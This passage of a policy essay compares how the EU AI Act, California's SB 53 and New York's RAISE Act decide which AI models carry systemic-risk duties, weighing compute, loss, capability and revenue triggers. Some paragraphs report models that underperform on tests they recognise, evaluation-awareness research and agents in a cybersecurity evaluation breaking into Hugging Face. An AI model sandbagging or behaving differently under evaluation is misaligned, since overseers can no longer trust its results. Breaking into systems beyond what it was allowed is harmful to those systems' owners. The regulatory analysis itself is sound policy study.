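Designation is the more open-ended part. The criteria in Annex XIII, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the model's size, its training data and computing power, the kinds of input and output it handles, its test results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and how many people use it. Officials have to decide how much weight to give each one, a difficulty Diver also found with lists of factors for judging pilots. The European Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents.

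One criterion, reach, includes a numerical rule. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission must still consider the other criteria. Its research centre published an outside study of reach, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues' *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025). Reach alone is a poor measure of danger, because 10,000 firms might use a harmless translation model, while a dangerous model has no business users before its release.

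### Estimating training compute

A simple formula gives a good estimate of the operations that a developer needs to train a language model:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

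One of the Commission's examples, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by 6 gives 7.5 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the amount that triggers the presumption. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold.

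A provider can also estimate training compute from the hardware used. In another of the Commission's examples, training took 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips for 6.5 × 10^23 operations. At that rate, a company with 10,000 such chips would reach 10^25 operations in about 24 days. At a hypothetical rental price of $2 per chip per hour, training would cost about $11 million, which is a lot for a university but not for a well-funded start-up.

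For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only those parameters. DeepSeek-V3, released by a Chinese lab in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the correct estimate is 3.3 × 10^24, below the EU threshold. An official who multiplied by all 671 billion would get 6 × 10^25 and wrongly presume systemic risk.

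### Thresholds in California and New York

California and New York combine a threshold for the model with one for the company. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. They must publish basic information about new models and report critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

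New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models. Later amendments replaced this test with California's revenue threshold, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. A lab with billions from investors and no products to sell would have exceeded the spending threshold but is below the revenue threshold.

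| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | More than 10^25 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Annual revenue | No threshold | More than $500 million for the heaviest duties | More than $500 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25) | Presumed to have systemic risk | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |

California's thresholds are closer to a pure rule than the EU's. A developer cannot gain an exemption by proving that its model is harmless, and no agency can extend the law to a dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 operations. A state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only legislators can adopt them.

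### The case for counting operations

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can estimate before training whether a model will exceed it. The developer has to buy or rent chips before training starts, so it knows months in advance roughly how many operations it will use and can prepare safety tests before the model exists. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, states that people may understand a model's full capabilities better only after its release, which is too late for duties meant to apply beforehand.

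The threshold is also easy to apply. A small developer can confirm that it falls below the threshold by multiplying three numbers, without paying a lawyer to interpret "high impact". An inspector who doubts a large developer's estimate can compare it with chip purchases, cloud bills and training logs. By contrast, someone who doubts a provider's description of a hiring tool may have to argue about what "preparatory" means.

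The preamble calls the compute figure an "initial threshold" and describes compute as one relevant approximation of capability. Legislators did not claim that the operations themselves are dangerous, so the case for using compute depends on how well it continues to approximate capability.

### Capabilities that training compute misses

DeepSeek showed how far efficiency can weaken a compute threshold. In January 2025, the lab released R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3 that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and programming tests. Even with the extra training, R1's total compute was probably well below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission could have tried to designate R1 as a model with systemic risk, but the Act's compute-based presumption would not have applied.

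More training compute does not always mean a better model, even within one company. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI got large returns from post-training, in which developers train a model that has already learned to predict text to reason and follow instructions. Post-training had used so little of the total compute that OpenAI could expand it greatly and still use less overall than for GPT-4.5. This is stronger evidence against ranking models by compute than against using a threshold, because both models were probably far above 10^25.

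Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, poses a harder problem because the total depends on whether the larger model's own training counts. Suppose a teacher model with 400 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens, and a developer trains a student with 30 billion parameters on them. Writing the tokens takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10^23 operations. Training the student takes another 1.8 × 10^23, which brings the total to just under 10^24, a tenth of the EU threshold. If the law also counts the 3.8 × 10^25 operations used to train a teacher like Llama, the student's total is nearly four times the threshold.

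The preamble counts the generation of synthetic data towards the compute total. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) says that a smaller variant still counts as general-purpose if the larger model behind it met the test. This approach works when one company owns both models, but a developer that distils a rival's model may not know how much compute the rival used and has no reason to ask. New York's 2025 text dealt with this problem more directly by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute.

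The EU total includes only compute used before deployment, so it excludes inference-time compute, which a model uses while answering. A customer can often get better answers by letting a reasoning model work for an hour instead of a minute. A model that is harmless with little inference-time compute may therefore be dangerous with more, even though its training compute has not changed.

### Which way to move the threshold

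Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission has more freedom here than with the high-risk list, where it can add uses only within eight fixed areas, but it has still been slow to act. In July 2025, Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* reported that France and Germany wanted a higher number to spare local firms, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note made the review of the threshold a priority for 2026 but put off work on the criteria for systemic risk.

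By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, although tens of models were likely to pass it within months, as Bertuzzi found in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The Act as amended in July still set the threshold at 10^25.

The Act gives the Commission reasons to raise the threshold and reasons to lower it, which helps explain the delay. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year, a capability that required 10^25 operations in 2023 would require about 3.7 × 10^23 by 2026. A regulator worried about a fixed danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, should then lower the threshold. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which keep improving. If the best models in 2026 use 100 times as much compute as those of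 2023, a regulator who wants to cover only the most advanced models should raise the threshold.

Both changes could be right for different risks, but a single threshold cannot reflect both. Raising it would suit the Act's definition while leaving more of the old dangers uncovered.

### Pretraining loss as a trigger

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure that lies between compute and capability (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training. Perplexity expresses the same thing as a number of choices. A loss of 0.76 is a perplexity of about 2.1, so the model is roughly as uncertain as if choosing between two equally likely tokens. Developers would not go below an agreed loss until they had better ways to understand and monitor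 their models.

A loss threshold captures some efficiency gains that a compute threshold misses. If a developer trains an equally good predictor with half the compute, the model still meets the loss threshold.

It can also change quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the losses of 13 OpenAI models. Cotra and Denain, with Cunningham, report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken 2.7 years at the old rate but takes less than five months at the new one, so it could happen entirely between two annual reviews of a threshold.

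The acceleration does not prove that compute has become a worse proxy. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary research and a lot more computing power almost at once. A compute threshold would have registered the added computing power. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need each model's training compute as well as its loss and release date.

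The larger weakness of loss is that it leaves out post-training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the later model was far more capable. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, a rival developer, published figures in which GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). A limit on loss would therefore treat the two models as equals. Kaplan warns that developers would respond to such a limit by expanding reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards successful outputs, and that this could be more dangerous.

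Loss per token is also difficult to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 760. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.76 and 0.58. An outside body could fix this by measuring loss per character on a shared text.

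Deliberate manipulation would be harder to stop. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover give the example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, so it would never reach the limit. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might disagree about a developer that switched to a new training method for good reasons and got a worse score as a side effect. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance. They would favour it much more if it also stopped developers from stockpiling better training methods to use as soon as the limit was relaxed.

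### Testing what a model can do

A capability trigger classifies models by what they can do, which is what worries legislators. It can be a standard, like "high impact capabilities", or a rule that names a test and a passing score. Either could cover R1 or a distilled model without anyone counting the operations used in training.

Capability test results usually come after the developer has spent most of the training money. A developer can test partly trained models, but their abilities may improve sharply in post-training, and customers may later add tools that make the model more capable. The law would have to require new tests after major changes and specify how much the tester may spend on each task. A model that solves 30% of a set of hacking tasks when the tester spends $10 on each might solve 60% at $1,000 each, so whether it meets a 50% threshold could depend on the budget.

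The tests themselves are also a problem. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. A fixed benchmark becomes useless as a trigger once every leading model gets nearly full marks, and officials then have to replace it, as they would an outdated list entry. Delay does more harm when capabilities improve faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of faster progress on three of four capability measures and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models.

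Developers that want to stay below a capability threshold could test carelessly or train a model to do badly on known tests. A model may also recognise a test on its own. In METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor describe an experiment with 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers want) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to distinguish the two kinds, often because something about the setting looked fake. This makes a low score less reassuring, although it does not show that the models scored lower on purpose.

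### Regulating the developer

A revenue threshold avoids the need to measure computing power or capability. An accountant can apply it, and redesigning a model does not change the result. It also places the duties on companies that can afford them, which addresses much of the complaint that start-ups spend a fifth of their funding on compliance.

Company-wide duties address some dangers better than duties attached to a product, because a system can do damage before anyone sells it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California requires large developers to address catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The EU AI Act generally applies to models on the market, but *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies that it may also cover models they never release.

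But revenue is a bad measure of danger. Suppose a lab trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations in 2027, when it has no sales, and earns $2 billion in 2028. California's heaviest duties would not apply to the lab until 2029. The rule about affiliates stops the lab from splitting its revenue between sister companies, but the lab could postpone sales or take money from investors instead of customers.

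Four hypothetical models show where the triggers disagree:

| Model | EU presumption | California's heaviest duties | Test of current capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ageing model from a rich company, 4 × 10^25 operations | Covered | Not covered by this model alone | Not covered |
| A start-up's distilled model, 10^24 operations, almost as good as the best | Covered only if the teacher's training counts | Not covered | Covered, once someone tests it |
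| A leading model from a lab without revenue, 3 × 10^26 operations | Covered | Not covered, but lighter duties apply | Covered |
| A rich company's leading model that does badly on tests it recognises, 3 × 10^26 operations | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

How a law combines triggers matters as much as which ones it uses. California reserves its heaviest duties for companies that pass two thresholds. This spares small firms, but a company can avoid those duties by staying below either threshold. The EU covers a model that meets any one of its conditions, then lets the provider argue that the model should be exempt. If a developer stops training just below 10^25 floating-point operations, the Commission can still designate the model. This makes stopping early less attractive, provided that the Commission has enough staff to identify such models.

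### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) addresses the same uncertainty by recommending that the form of the law change over time. Regulators of the most advanced AI would begin with broad principles, which are a kind of standard, such as a duty to develop it safely. They would closely supervise how each company complies and write more specific rules as they learn what works.

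Schuett and co-authors would vary the level of detail between requirements. For each one, policymakers would ask how specific it should be at most and who should specify it. The paper applies these questions to nine safety practices, including model evaluations, security, vulnerability reporting and labels for AI-generated material. The proposal assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. The argument for starting with principles is much weaker if developers use the freedom to do as little as possible or the regulator cannot supervise them.

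This argument is mainly about duties and applies only partly to classification. A company can discuss a vague duty with its regulator if it knows it is covered, but it may never contact the regulator if it cannot tell. This supports using a numerical threshold to decide who must report, as the EU and California do, while leaving more of the safety duties open-ended.

The Commission could keep a low compute threshold for notification and use what it learns from notified models to choose capability tests for the heavier duties. If a test predicted real harm well for several years, it could become a rule. This would extend Schuett and co-authors' approach to the trigger. It would work only if regulators learn faster than the models change, which Kinniment and colleagues' findings suggest will be difficult.

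Kaplow's argument about frequency also favours more individual judgement here than for hiring tools. There are only tens of these models, they differ greatly, and a mistake about one could affect millions of people, so it is worth spending a lot of money to assess each one carefully. But Stan reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026, which would be fewer than one person per model if 50 models passed the threshold.
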